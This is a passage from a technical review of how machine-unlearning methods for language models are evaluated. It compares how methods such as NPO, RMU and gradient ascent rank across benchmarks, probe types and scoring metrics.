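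In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) asked about forgotten TOFU authors with five kinds of prompt, ranging from direct and reformulated questions to prompts designed to extract the answer. Their method, also called Cascade, weakens activations associated with the forget set and lowers the probability of its answers. Averaged over the five kinds of prompt, models unlearned with Cascade gave the exact answer 0.10% of the time, and those unlearned with NPO never did. The order reverses when leakage is measured by word overlap, with Cascade at 0.043 and NPO at 0.268.

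Yu and colleagues interpret NPO's overlap as partial recovery that exact matching misses. But in their main results on Llama-3.2-3B, a retain model had an overlap of 0.386 on the forget questions, because much of an answer's wording can be guessed. If the two overlap scores are comparable, NPO's 0.268 can be explained without any remaining knowledge, and Cascade's 0.043 could indicate over-forgetting.

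### Inverted questions, blanks and chains

UGBench and Cascade mostly rephrase a question. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests questions that are further from the original. They cover facts the models already know, taken from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links two things, such as a film and its director. The models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, unlearned these facts only from direct questions. The held-out prompts are paraphrases, inverted questions, and chains of two or three facts, each in both question and fill-in-the-blank form.

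Dahal and colleagues kept only probes that their original models could answer. They score forgetting as 1 minus the word overlap with the correct answer, so higher means more forgotten. These are the results for probes in question form, with two- and three-step chains combined:

| Model | Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverted | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
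| | Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 |
| | NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 |
| | DPO variant | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.380 |
| | NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 | 0.778 |
| | NPO | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.730 | 0.998 |
| | DPO variant | 0.833 | 0.790 | 0.598 | 0.899 |
| | NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 |

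Dahal and colleagues introduced NEDS, which combines NPO's forget loss with ordinary training on neighbouring facts. The full comparison covers eight methods, including two that edit stored facts and one that only instructs the model to refuse, but it does not include RMU.

NPO makes Llama forget less as questions move away from the training data. Overlap with the correct answer falls from 0.926 to 0.365 on direct questions, from 0.888 to 0.594 on multi-step ones, and only from 0.904 to 0.791 on inverted ones. NPO makes Mistral forget almost completely on every question type except inverted ones. Before unlearning, Mistral already scores only 0.582 on multi-step questions, so a score of 0.6 would mean almost no forgetting.

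To see whether the order also changes, one can compare all eight methods on each probe with their order on direct questions:

| Held-out probe | Tau, Llama-3-8B | Tau, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased question | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Direct fact as a blank | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Multi-step question | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Inverted question | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The three values of 0.96 on Llama involve no reversals. They are below 1 only because two methods tie on direct questions. Multi-step questions on Llama therefore clearly show weaker forgetting without a change in the order of the methods. The 0.68 for blanks on Mistral partly reflects tiny differences, since the top three methods there are within 0.001 of each other.

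Of the probes, only inversion changes the methods' ranking on both models. On Mistral, gradient ascent drops from third place to last, with a score of 0.322, below the original model's 0.364, and NPO moves from second to first. On Llama, gradient ascent slightly overtakes NPO on inverted questions (0.236 to 0.209), although NPO is far ahead on direct ones. Gradient ascent loses that lead when the same inverted facts are tested with fill-in-the-blank questions, where it scores 0.242 and NPO scores 0.248.

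There is another reason to be cautious about the gradient ascent results on Llama. Dahal and colleagues report that the average probability of the correct answer on direct questions rose from 0.943 to 0.995 after gradient ascent, when it should have fallen. If something went wrong in that run, its position relative to NPO is not evidence about the gradient ascent objective.

UGBench also tests short factual questions with inverted and one-step reasoning probes. In one example, the original fact is that Prince William is Prince Charles's son. The inverted question asks who William's father is, and the reasoning question asks when Charles's son was born. A third probe replaces "Prince Charles" with his full name. Gradient ascent and NPO score within two points of each other on all three probes and all three metrics, so these results give no reason to prefer either. UGBench also uses a different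 forget set for each probe and doesn't report scores on the direct questions for these sets, so it can't show whether the models forgot less on the harder questions or had forgotten little to begin with.

The ranking also depends on the kind of fact. When Dahal and colleagues tested a Llama model on Wikidata facts, NPO beat both editing methods on direct questions. They repeated part of the test on the same model with everyday knowledge, such as what an object is for. Gradient ascent and NPO had little effect on this knowledge, and the two editing methods appeared to do better.

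### Six ways to reach a fact indirectly

Most multi-step tests use chains like the lake question, but Qian and colleagues use six logical structures, with facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. They apply six existing methods to each of three models: gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors, PALU and AS. PALU flattens the model's preferences among its most likely words, and AS shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set.

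The structures work as follows:

- A chain question goes from one fact to a second.
- A rule question applies a general rule to a case. Every Seeker in the game of Quidditch must catch the Snitch and Harry is a Seeker, so what must Harry do?
- An alias question uses another name for the same person or thing.
- A shared-property question asks what two things have in common. The owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are one example.
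- A backward question gives a rule whose consequence doesn't hold and asks what follows about its premise.
- An elimination question rules out one possible answer and asks for another. If the Minister for Magic is not Scrimgeour, who is it?

Their score compares the accuracy of the unlearned model with that of the original on the same type of question:

$$\text{Forget quality} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

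This differs from TOFU's measure of the same name, which is a p-value. A score of 100% means the model gets every question wrong, and 0% means unlearning didn't change its accuracy. A negative score means the model answers more questions correctly after unlearning. AS scores −54.8% on rule questions with Llama, so the model got about 1.55 times as many right as before. Its original accuracy on these questions must have been below 65%, because the new accuracy can't exceed 100%. The training evidently made the model better at answering this type of question, though Qian and colleagues don't explain how.

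These are the scores for the three main objectives, in percent:

| Model | Method | Single-step | Chain | Rule | Alias | Shared property | Backward | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| | NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| | RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
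| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 84.0 | 7.4 |
| | NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 4.7 |
| | RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 19.0 | 10.8 | 31.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Gradient ascent | 17.6 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 55.5 | 17.6 |
| | NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 66.1 | 41.8 | 15.9 |
| | RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 41.8 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 29.5 |

The ranking of methods changes here even where forgetting does not weaken. Gradient ascent makes Llama forget more on four of the six structures than on single-step questions. Of the three objectives, RMU has the lowest single-step score on two models and the middle score on the third, but it has the highest score on elimination questions on all three. For these objectives, the tau between the single-step and elimination rankings is −0.33 on each model.

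With all six methods included, the agreement with the single-step order is:

| Structure | Tau, Llama-3.1-8B | Tau, Qwen3-14B | Tau, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Rule | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Alias | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Shared property | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Backward | 0.73 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Elimination | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.07 |

Chain questions preserve the order of methods fairly well on every model, which agrees with GONE. A benchmark that adds only chain questions would therefore tend to confirm its existing ranking. The effects of the other question structures are less consistent. For example, alias questions leave the order unchanged on Qwen3-14B but scramble it on Llama.

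Switching models changes the rankings about as much as the most disruptive question types do. The tau between the single-step rankings on Llama and Qwen3-14B is −0.20, and for the other two pairs of models it is 0.07 and 0.20.

#### Why elimination resists some methods

Elimination questions are among the hardest to suppress for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors on all three models. Qian and colleagues observe the pattern but don't test a cause. The question may help the model by naming one candidate and ruling it out, which directs the model to the few that remain. Even if unlearning has made the correct answer less likely, it may still be the most likely of those.

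PALU, AS and RMU suppress elimination questions well on Llama, scoring between 71% and 81%, so elimination alone does not explain the difficulty. For PALU and AS, backward and rule questions are often harder.

#### Why RMU varies between models

RMU's elimination scores range from 14.3% on Qwen3-14B to 81.3% on Llama. Qian and colleagues suggest that RMU depends on how each model arranges knowledge in its activations. That is plausible, but they also tuned every method separately for each model, so stronger settings on one model could produce the same differences. They didn't run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

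On Llama, RMU scores 81.6% on alias questions but 22.0% on single-step ones, even though an alias question is nearly the same as a direct question. PALU (76.0% and 21.0%) and AS (61.5% and 5.8%) show the same gap, and all three methods also score high on shared-property and elimination questions. Much of the reordering on Llama depends on this pattern. It would be surprising if three such different objectives all made a model forget a fact under an alias while it still knew the fact under the usual name. A better explanation could be something about those question sets, or about how the unlearned Llama models format their answers to them.

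It is also unclear whether the published scores come from the Wikidata facts or the Harry Potter books. The text gives PALU a forget quality of 93.0% for Llama on Wikidata facts, which is higher than any of its scores in the main table. According to the same passage, PALU halved the model's performance on a set of reasoning tasks, while RMU preserved 99.2% of it. A model that reasons worse will fail more multi-step questions even if it hasn't forgotten the facts, so part of PALU's score probably reflects lost ability.

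Attempts to undo unlearning also recover a larger share of multi-step questions than of single-step ones. After 4-bit quantization, Llama unlearned with RMU recovered 59.2% of the single-step questions that unlearning had suppressed and 76.3% of the multi-step ones. Most of the methods show the same pattern, though AS on Llama does not. These results are only for English. Qian and colleagues mention that questions that make a model reason in another language could be a leak, but they didn't test any.

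### The same claim in another format

Reworded and fill-in-the-blank questions still resemble the training data. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) changed the format entirely. They extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote questions about each in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank, and assertion–reason, which asks whether a stated reason explains a statement. They then split the questions into two sets that cover the same claims in different formats. A model unlearns from one set and is tested on the other to see whether it has lost the claim or only the answers it trained on.

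The claims come from computer science, from medicine, and from papers that journals later retracted. The base models are OLMo-3-7B, whose training data included these papers, and Llama-3-8B. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers after unlearning from the first set, along with MMLU accuracy:

| Model | Method | Questions used in training | Same claims, other formats | MMLU |
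|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Original | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| | GradDiff | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| | NPO with retain term | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| | GradDiff | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| | NPO with retain term | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

On OLMo, GradDiff removes about half of the correct answers on the training questions but only 7% of those in the other formats. On the medical claims, a second measure, which rises with forgetting, was also much higher for the training questions (7.84) than for the held-out ones (0.36). Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns without removing the claim itself.

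NPO on Llama is an exception that their conclusion doesn't mention. Its effect carries over fully to the other formats, both here and on the medical claims. But its MMLU score falls by almost 14 points, and three of the four formats offer fixed choices, so guessing alone gets some answers right. A score of 12.8% may therefore reflect damage to the model's ability to answer as well as forgetting.

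The study mostly shows weaker forgetting and gives only weak evidence that methods change rank. GradDiff and NPO keep their order in nine of the twelve comparisons, which cover three groups of claims, two models and two directions of transfer. In each of the three reversals, the methods differ by less than four points on one of the two tests. The base model affects their order more. On the training questions for medical and retracted claims, GradDiff always produces more forgetting on OLMo, and NPO always produces more on Llama.

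The format of the training questions also affects how much a model forgets. Paul and colleagues report that training on true-or-false and assertion–reason questions strengthens forgetting, as does training on more paraphrases of the same claim. The training questions are therefore part of the method, and two papers could use the same loss but report different generalization because one trained on a single fill-in-the-blank question per fact and the other on several formats.

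### Who writes the probes

Three of the five studies introduce an unlearning method along with their test, and in each, that method does best on most of the new probes. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers who have listed the ways a fact can leak will naturally design a method to prevent those leaks and write probes from the same list.

NEDS's training includes questions about neighbouring facts, which Dahal and colleagues take from the same kind of database as the probes. The method can therefore learn how the GONE benchmark distinguishes a fact from its neighbours. On GONE's direct questions, NEDS scores 1.000 on Llama and gradient ascent 0.235.

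On RWKU, which other researchers built, the gap on questions reverses. The model answers 58.8% of forget questions after NEDS and 53.2% after gradient ascent, compared with 76.4% originally. NEDS is still much more effective on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank prompts, where the model answers 38.4% after NEDS and 67.0% after gradient ascent. But accuracy on neighbouring facts, which NEDS was designed to protect, falls from 90.7% to 57.7% after NEDS and only to 85.3% after gradient ascent.

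The result is unstable even within GONE. In a separate experiment on Llama that varies the quality of the neighbouring facts, the unaltered version of NEDS scores 0.062 on direct questions, about the same as a model with no unlearning. Dahal and colleagues don't explain the difference from 1.000.

PerMU does not do best on UGBench's alias probe, even though it works by disrupting the words that name a subject and the probe changes exactly those words. Task vectors leave slightly less knowledge on that probe than PerMU does, and a plain instruction to behave as if the subject were unknown leaves far less.

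The studies by Qian and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues tested only existing methods, which removes the most direct conflict. But language models wrote the questions from a separate prompt for each structure or format, so the questions follow fixed categories that a future method could train on. Although human reviewers gave Qian and colleagues' questions average quality scores above 98 out of 100, a clear and logically correct question can still follow a pattern that a method has learned to suppress.

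Test questions are more informative when the people writing them know the fact to be forgotten but don't know the benchmark's categories, the training questions or the methods being tested. These writers would mix question types that benchmarks keep separate, for example by using an alias in an inverted question. If a method led because it matched the benchmark's categories, its lead should shrink on these mixed questions, even if it still does well on new examples from every category.

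## The same methods on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and RWKU

If a method leads because it suits one benchmark's questions, it may lose that lead on another benchmark. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 each ran several of the main objectives in one setup on at least two benchmarks, although none covers all four objectives on all four benchmarks. The rankings change between benchmarks, but also between parts of one benchmark and between two studies that use the same benchmark, model and metric.

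### Ranks in three studies

Kim and colleagues ran GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on TOFU, WMDP and PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared GradDiff with NPO on TOFU and added SimNPO on MUSE. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, which extends existing benchmarks, and tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter. In Who's Harry Potter, the model must forget novels it learned about in its original training.

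The table ranks the methods by forgetting alone, with 1 as the best and "=" for a tie. It leaves out the methods that the first two studies introduce. For Hu and colleagues, it uses the versions with a retain term, which keeps outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. "Separate" means the researchers tuned each method for each benchmark, model and forget set. A dash under tuning means the paper's main text describes no tuning of these methods.

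| Study | Benchmark | Model | Metric | Tuning | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | TOFU 1% | Llama-3.1-8B | Forget Quality | Separate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| | TOFU 5% | Llama-3.1-8B | Forget Quality | Separate | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| | TOFU 10% | Llama-3.1-8B | Forget Quality | Separate | 2= | 2= | 2= | 1 |
| | TOFU 1% | Llama-3.2-3B | Forget Quality | Separate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
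| | TOFU 1% | Llama-3.2-1B | Forget Quality | Separate | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| | TOFU 5% and 10% | Llama-3.2-3B and 1B | Forget Quality | Separate | 3= | 3= | 2 | 1 |
| | PISTOL | Llama-2-7B | Forget Quality | Separate | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| | PISTOL | Qwen2.5-7B | Forget Quality | Separate | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| | PISTOL | Qwen3-4B | Forget Quality | Separate | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| | WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | Accuracy | Separate | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
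| | WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | Accuracy | Separate | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | TOFU 10% | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Forget efficacy | – | 2 | 1 | | |
| | MUSE news and books | Llama-2-7B and ICLM-7B | Knowledge, lowest first | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| | MUSE news and books | Llama-2-7B and ICLM-7B | Knowledge, closest to retrained model | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Hu and colleagues | TOFU, WMDP and RWKU | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Word overlap | – | 2 | 1 | | |

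No method always ranks first. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, SimNPO and RMU together have most of the first places, while NPO is last or tied for last in most rows.

In the study by Zare Zade and colleagues, the model trained with GradDiff fails in much the same way on TOFU and MUSE, but GradDiff ranks last on TOFU and first on MUSE. On the MUSE news articles, the model's knowledge score is 1.9 for the forget set and 0.7 for the retain set, compared with 32.8 and 56.0 for a model retrained without the forgotten articles. The 1.9 counts as excellent under MUSE's default scoring. TOFU's forget efficacy score is a harmonic mean that includes the variety of tokens in an answer, so it penalizes repetitive gibberish. On the 10% task, GradDiff scores 0.01 out of 100, compared with 73.04 for NPO. GradDiff also comes last on MUSE if the methods are ranked by closeness to the retrained model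 instead.

Rankings agree more across tasks when the scoring rule stays the same. Zare Zade and colleagues also used their TOFU metrics to test how well methods unlearn facts about real people that a model already knew. For the six methods tested on both tasks, the forget efficacy rankings on TOFU 10% and on real people have a tau of 0.47. When the methods are ranked by the average of forget efficacy and utility, tau rises to 0.60, and the refusal method IDK+AP ranks first on both tasks.

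### Keeping the model and metric the same

None of the three studies tests two benchmarks with exactly the same model and metric. The closest case is Hu and colleagues' comparison of TOFU with Who's Harry Potter, which uses two versions of Llama-2-7B. They measured how much of the original model's answer reappears after unlearning, so lower is better:

| Method | Who's Harry Potter | TOFU 10% | WMDP | RWKU |
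|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.266 | 0.122 | 0.183 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.282 | 0.471 | 0.159 | 0.185 |
| NPO | 0.280 | 0.393 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.277 | 0.457 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.406 | 0.212 | 0.301 |

SCRUB is an older method that trains the model away from its original outputs on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. Gradient ascent without a retain term is the best method on TOFU and the worst on Who's Harry Potter, and the tau between the two rankings is −0.20. This is weak evidence of a reversal because four of the five scores on Who's Harry Potter lie within 0.014 of each other. The five methods rank in the same order on WMDP and RWKU, even though the base models come from different developers. Both benchmarks test knowledge that the model learned in its original training.

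These rankings may mostly reflect how strongly each method was applied. Hu and colleagues also measured word overlap on the retain questions, where higher is better. In 39 of the 40 pairs of methods across the four benchmarks, the method that forgets more also retains less; the exception is NPO and SCRUB on TOFU. If gradient ascent with stronger settings would forget as much as NPO and retain as much, the ranking contains little information about the objectives.

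When the model and metric are held fixed, the remaining reversals are between parts of the same benchmark. In Kim and colleagues' TOFU results, SimNPO beats RMU on all three models when the task is to forget 1% of the data, but RMU beats SimNPO on all three when it is 5%. On WMDP, RMU beats GradDiff by 4.6 points on biology but loses to it by 7.2 points on cybersecurity.

The TOFU reversal is partly due to the small number of questions in the 1% task. On Llama-3.2-3B, SimNPO scores 0.23 on that task and RMU scores 0.10. With 40 questions, these scores correspond to gaps from the retain model of nine or ten questions for SimNPO and eleven for RMU. On the 5% task, which has 200 questions, SimNPO scores 0.01 and RMU scores 0.39, corresponding to gaps of about 33 and 18 questions. RMU's lead on the 5% task is therefore much better supported than SimNPO's lead on the 1% task.

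By this calculation, SimNPO also moved closer to the retain model as the forget set grew, with the gap shrinking from about 24% of the questions to about 17%. Its score still fell from 0.23 to 0.01 because the statistical test detects smaller differences when it has more questions. Kim and colleagues instead interpret such falls as evidence that output-based methods fail to cope with larger forget sets.

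Two studies can also disagree when the benchmark, model and metric are all the same. In Gupta and colleagues' Forget Quality results for Llama-3.2-3B, NPO is far ahead of RMU on the 5% and 10% tasks. Kim and colleagues found RMU ahead on both, with NPO at 0.00. The difference must come from training settings or implementation, so when two studies on different benchmarks rank methods differently, that alone doesn't show that the benchmark is the cause.

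### Why a method might do best where it was introduced

Zhang and colleagues introduced NPO with experiments on TOFU, and Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with WMDP. We have reason to expect each method to do best on the benchmark used in its original paper.

TOFU and MUSE test what Dorna and colleagues call fine-grained unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples. The unlearning data contains the exact text that taught the model the facts. WMDP and RWKU are open-ended, because the developer wants to remove everything about a field or a person, and the model may have learned it from thousands of texts that nobody can list. Lowering the probability of a particular answer suits fine-grained tasks. RMU, which scrambles activations, may suit open-ended ones, because a new question about viruses probably produces activations similar to those of the virology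 papers used in unlearning.

The same property could hurt RMU on TOFU. Questions about forgotten and retained authors have nearly the same form and subject, so their activations may be hard to separate. PISTOL makes this harder because the companies in the forgotten contract also appear in contracts that the model should remember.

Text length affects NPO because the weight it gives a text depends on $r$, the probability of the whole text relative to its probability before unlearning. Suppose unlearning has made every token 1% less likely. For a 20-token answer, $r=0.99^{20}=0.82$, and with $\beta=1$ the weight is still 0.90. For a 512-token document, the length at which Kim and colleagues cut off the biology papers, $r=0.99^{512}=0.006$ and the weight is 0.01. NPO would therefore almost stop training on the document after a tiny change in each token's probability. A smaller $\beta$ reduces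 this effect, and with $\beta=0.1$ the document's weight is 0.75. Kim and colleagues did search smaller values of $\beta$ on WMDP (0.01 to 0.2) than on TOFU (0.05 to 0.5).

SimNPO avoids this problem by averaging over tokens, and it beats NPO on both parts of WMDP. But Fan and colleagues found that NPO was less effective at unlearning the shorter answers in TOFU than the longer ones, so length must affect NPO in other ways too.

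The results support only half of the expected pattern. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, RMU beats NPO on both parts of WMDP, as expected. But it also beats NPO on all three PISTOL models and in six of the nine combinations of model and forget set on TOFU. NPO wins the other three combinations, two with the 1% forget set and one with the 5% set. The tuning may have put NPO at a disadvantage, since every method used the same learning rate on TOFU, and Lee and colleagues found that a higher rate improved NPO's depth score.

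RMU also does worse than usual on WMDP in this study. After RMU, Zephyr-7B still answers 45.2% of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 31.2% reported by Li and colleagues. The retain data may explain part of the difference, because Kim and colleagues used retain texts from the same subject as the forget texts. The model therefore had to lose the hazardous knowledge while keeping very similar material.

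Dorna and colleagues point out two formulations of NPO. In papers that reuse the benchmarks' original code, this difference may also cause NPO's rank to change between TOFU and MUSE.

### An outside comparison: SemEval-2025

In most comparisons, one research group chooses the settings for every method. A competition avoids this because each team tunes its own method. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organizers trained two OLMo models on invented short stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams developed their methods on public data and submitted code, which the organizers ran on private data within a time limit.

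The final score is the plain average of three numbers. The first is the harmonic mean of 12 results, one for each combination of task (completing a text or answering questions about it), data (forget or retain) and kind of text. The second is $1-2\,|\mathrm{AUC}-0.5|$, where AUC measures the success of a membership inference attack on the real biographies. This number is highest when the attack does no better than guessing. The third is MMLU accuracy. For the larger model, the organizers also excluded any entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, 75% of the original model's.

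| Team | Approach | Task score, 7B | Attack score, 7B | MMLU, 7B | Final, 7B | Final, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | GradDiff on a small set of added weights | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| ZJUKLAB | Merging two unlearned models | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.483 |
| YNU | GradDiff variant with random labels | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | Below top five |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | RMU on three layers | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.485 |
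| SHA256 | Reweighted GradDiff on early layers | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 (excluded) | 0.652 |

AILS-NTUA won on both models with a version of GradDiff, one of the oldest objectives in the comparison. It changed the training procedure rather than the objective, mixing small portions of the forget set with a large sample of retain data. On the 7B model, SHA256 had a slightly higher final score, so AILS-NTUA's win depended on the MMLU threshold. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a 46% fall in MMLU for this model. AILS-NTUA also won on the 1B model, which had no threshold and whose MMLU accuracy was near chance before unlearning.

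The order was fairly stable across model sizes. Three teams reached the top five on both models, and only ZJUKLAB and Mr. Snuffleupagus changed places. Their scores were 0.002 apart on the 1B model. The organizers' baselines were less stable. With the same settings, they made the 7B model forget too much and the 1B model too little.

Rankings by different parts of the score agree less than rankings on different model sizes. Among the official top five on the 7B model, the rankings by task score and attack score have a tau of −0.20. ZJUKLAB had the best task score but an attack score of only 0.048. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the model had not fully lost the information. But that score can mean an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024, and 0.024 would indicate over-forgetting. The team's paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that membership inference and word overlap aren't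 enough to establish successful unlearning.

The RMU entry had the highest MMLU accuracy of the five official teams on the 7B model but the lowest task score. This fits the idea that RMU is less suited to removing individual facts taught by fine-tuning, though another team might have scored higher by tuning the method better.

### Combining forget and retain questions

Most benchmarks ask about forgotten and retained material in separate prompts. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) put one question of each kind into the same prompt. They gave a model the birthplaces and birth dates of two TOFU authors, only one of whom it was meant to have forgotten, and asked it to name both. A retrained model invented an answer for the forgotten author and named the other correctly.

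When a prompt contained both a forget question and a retain question, unlearned models often treated the two alike. A model trained with a form of DPO to refuse forget questions refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and distorts them before they reach the model, missed the forgotten author and let the model answer both. Both methods had done well on retain questions asked alone, but their scores fell sharply when the questions came in pairs. Gradient ascent's score started lower but hardly changed.

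Hu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the test to four benchmarks in BLUR. They scored how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared, first when the question was asked alone and then when it followed a forget question. In this table, "+" means with a retain term, and GA is gradient ascent:

| Benchmark | Order, retain question alone | Order, combined questions | Tau |
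|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | GA, GA+, NPO, NPO+, SCRUB | NPO, GA+, GA, NPO+, SCRUB | 0.40 |
| TOFU | GA+, NPO+, NPO, SCRUB, GA | GA+, NPO+, GA, NPO, SCRUB | 0.60 |
| WMDP | SCRUB, GA+, GA, NPO+, NPO | SCRUB, GA+, NPO, GA, NPO+ | 0.60 |
| RWKU | SCRUB, GA+, GA, NPO+, NPO | SCRUB, GA+, GA, NPO+, NPO | 1.00 |

Every score falls, often by half or more, but the top-ranked method changes only on Who's Harry Potter. Gradient ascent on TOFU is again the exception to the steep falls, dropping only from 0.323 to 0.308. It overtakes both NPO, which falls from 0.523 to 0.299, and SCRUB, which falls from 0.484 to 0.277.

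Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods often match or beat newer ones. On combined questions, gradient ascent with a retain term beats the corresponding version of NPO on all four benchmarks. But it already does so when the retain question is asked alone, and it forgets less on all four. Combining the questions lets a simple method overtake newer ones only on TOFU. On Who's Harry Potter and WMDP, NPO overtakes gradient ascent instead, though by only 0.001 on WMDP.

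It is also hard to tell how much of the general fall comes from unlearning, because the comparison gives no score for the original model on combined questions. Even the original model may word an answer differently when it has to answer two questions. In one WMDP example, the original Zephyr model states Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone and another way in the combined prompt.

A smaller change has a clearer effect on RMU. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP unlearning data. The original model's accuracy generally rose, as expected when a wrong option becomes obviously irrelevant. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU. BLUR repeats this test with many terms. RMU falls from first (61.0%) to last (49.7%) among the five methods with printed scores, while none of the other four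 loses more than a point. The inserted term probably triggers the scrambling that RMU taught the model. NPO and gradient ascent instead make such terms less probable, which helps the model avoid the wrong option.

Training the unlearned models on harmless text can also change the ranking. On WMDP, NPO starts with less overlap than gradient ascent (0.080 versus 0.122). After training on general college biology, gradient ascent has very slightly less overlap (0.167 versus 0.169 for NPO). Training on text closer to the forgotten subject raises both scores much further, and NPO again has less overlap (0.261 versus 0.310).

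### Methods fitted to the test questions

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can score well on a benchmark without removing any knowledge. Almost every TOFU question–answer pair contains the author's full name, so they wrote a filter that searches for the forgotten names and replaces any matching response with a refusal. It answered all the retain questions correctly and blocked every forget question on the 1% and 5% tasks. On the 10% task it blocked 99.7% of them, missing only one pair that used just the author's last name.

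ECO had a less obvious shortcut on WMDP. The evaluation software put a line naming the subject before each question. Subjects in the retain set often included the word "college", as in "college biology", and those in the forget set did not. ECO's classifier, which had learned from the test questions, separated the two sets perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

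They then trained a simple classifier on half of the test questions. On the other half of the biology questions, it reduced accuracy to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%. It reduced accuracy more than RMU on chemistry (34.8% against 45.8%) but much less on cybersecurity (39.8% against 28.2%). When they trained the same kind of classifier on the WMDP documents instead, it performed at chance, because scientific articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. The first classifier therefore succeeded because it was trained on the test format, an advantage that RMU did not have.

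## Word overlap, language model judges and repeated sampling

When a model writes its own answers, evaluators must decide which ones reveal the forgotten fact. On TOFU, MUSE and RWKU, they usually use ROUGE, a word-overlap score.

ROUGE can give a low score to a correct answer in different words and a high score to a wrong answer that repeats the question's words, as in the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre. A model that leaks the fact can therefore rank as better at forgetting it than a model that gets it wrong, if the ranking is based on word overlap.

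*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows how much word order affects word-overlap scores. With "The capital of France is Paris" as the reference, "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.50 and "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, while the wrong answer, "The capital of France is Marseille", scores 0.83. These figures match a count that treats "The" and "the" as different words and attaches the comma to "France". Ignoring capitals and punctuation would raise the two correct answers to 0.67 and 0.50, still below the wrong one.

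Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't necessarily help. Cosine similarity compares two sentences by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the lists align. In two examples from *Leak@$k$*, an answer that names the wrong genre scores 0.83, and a correct answer to a different question scores only slightly higher, at 0.87.

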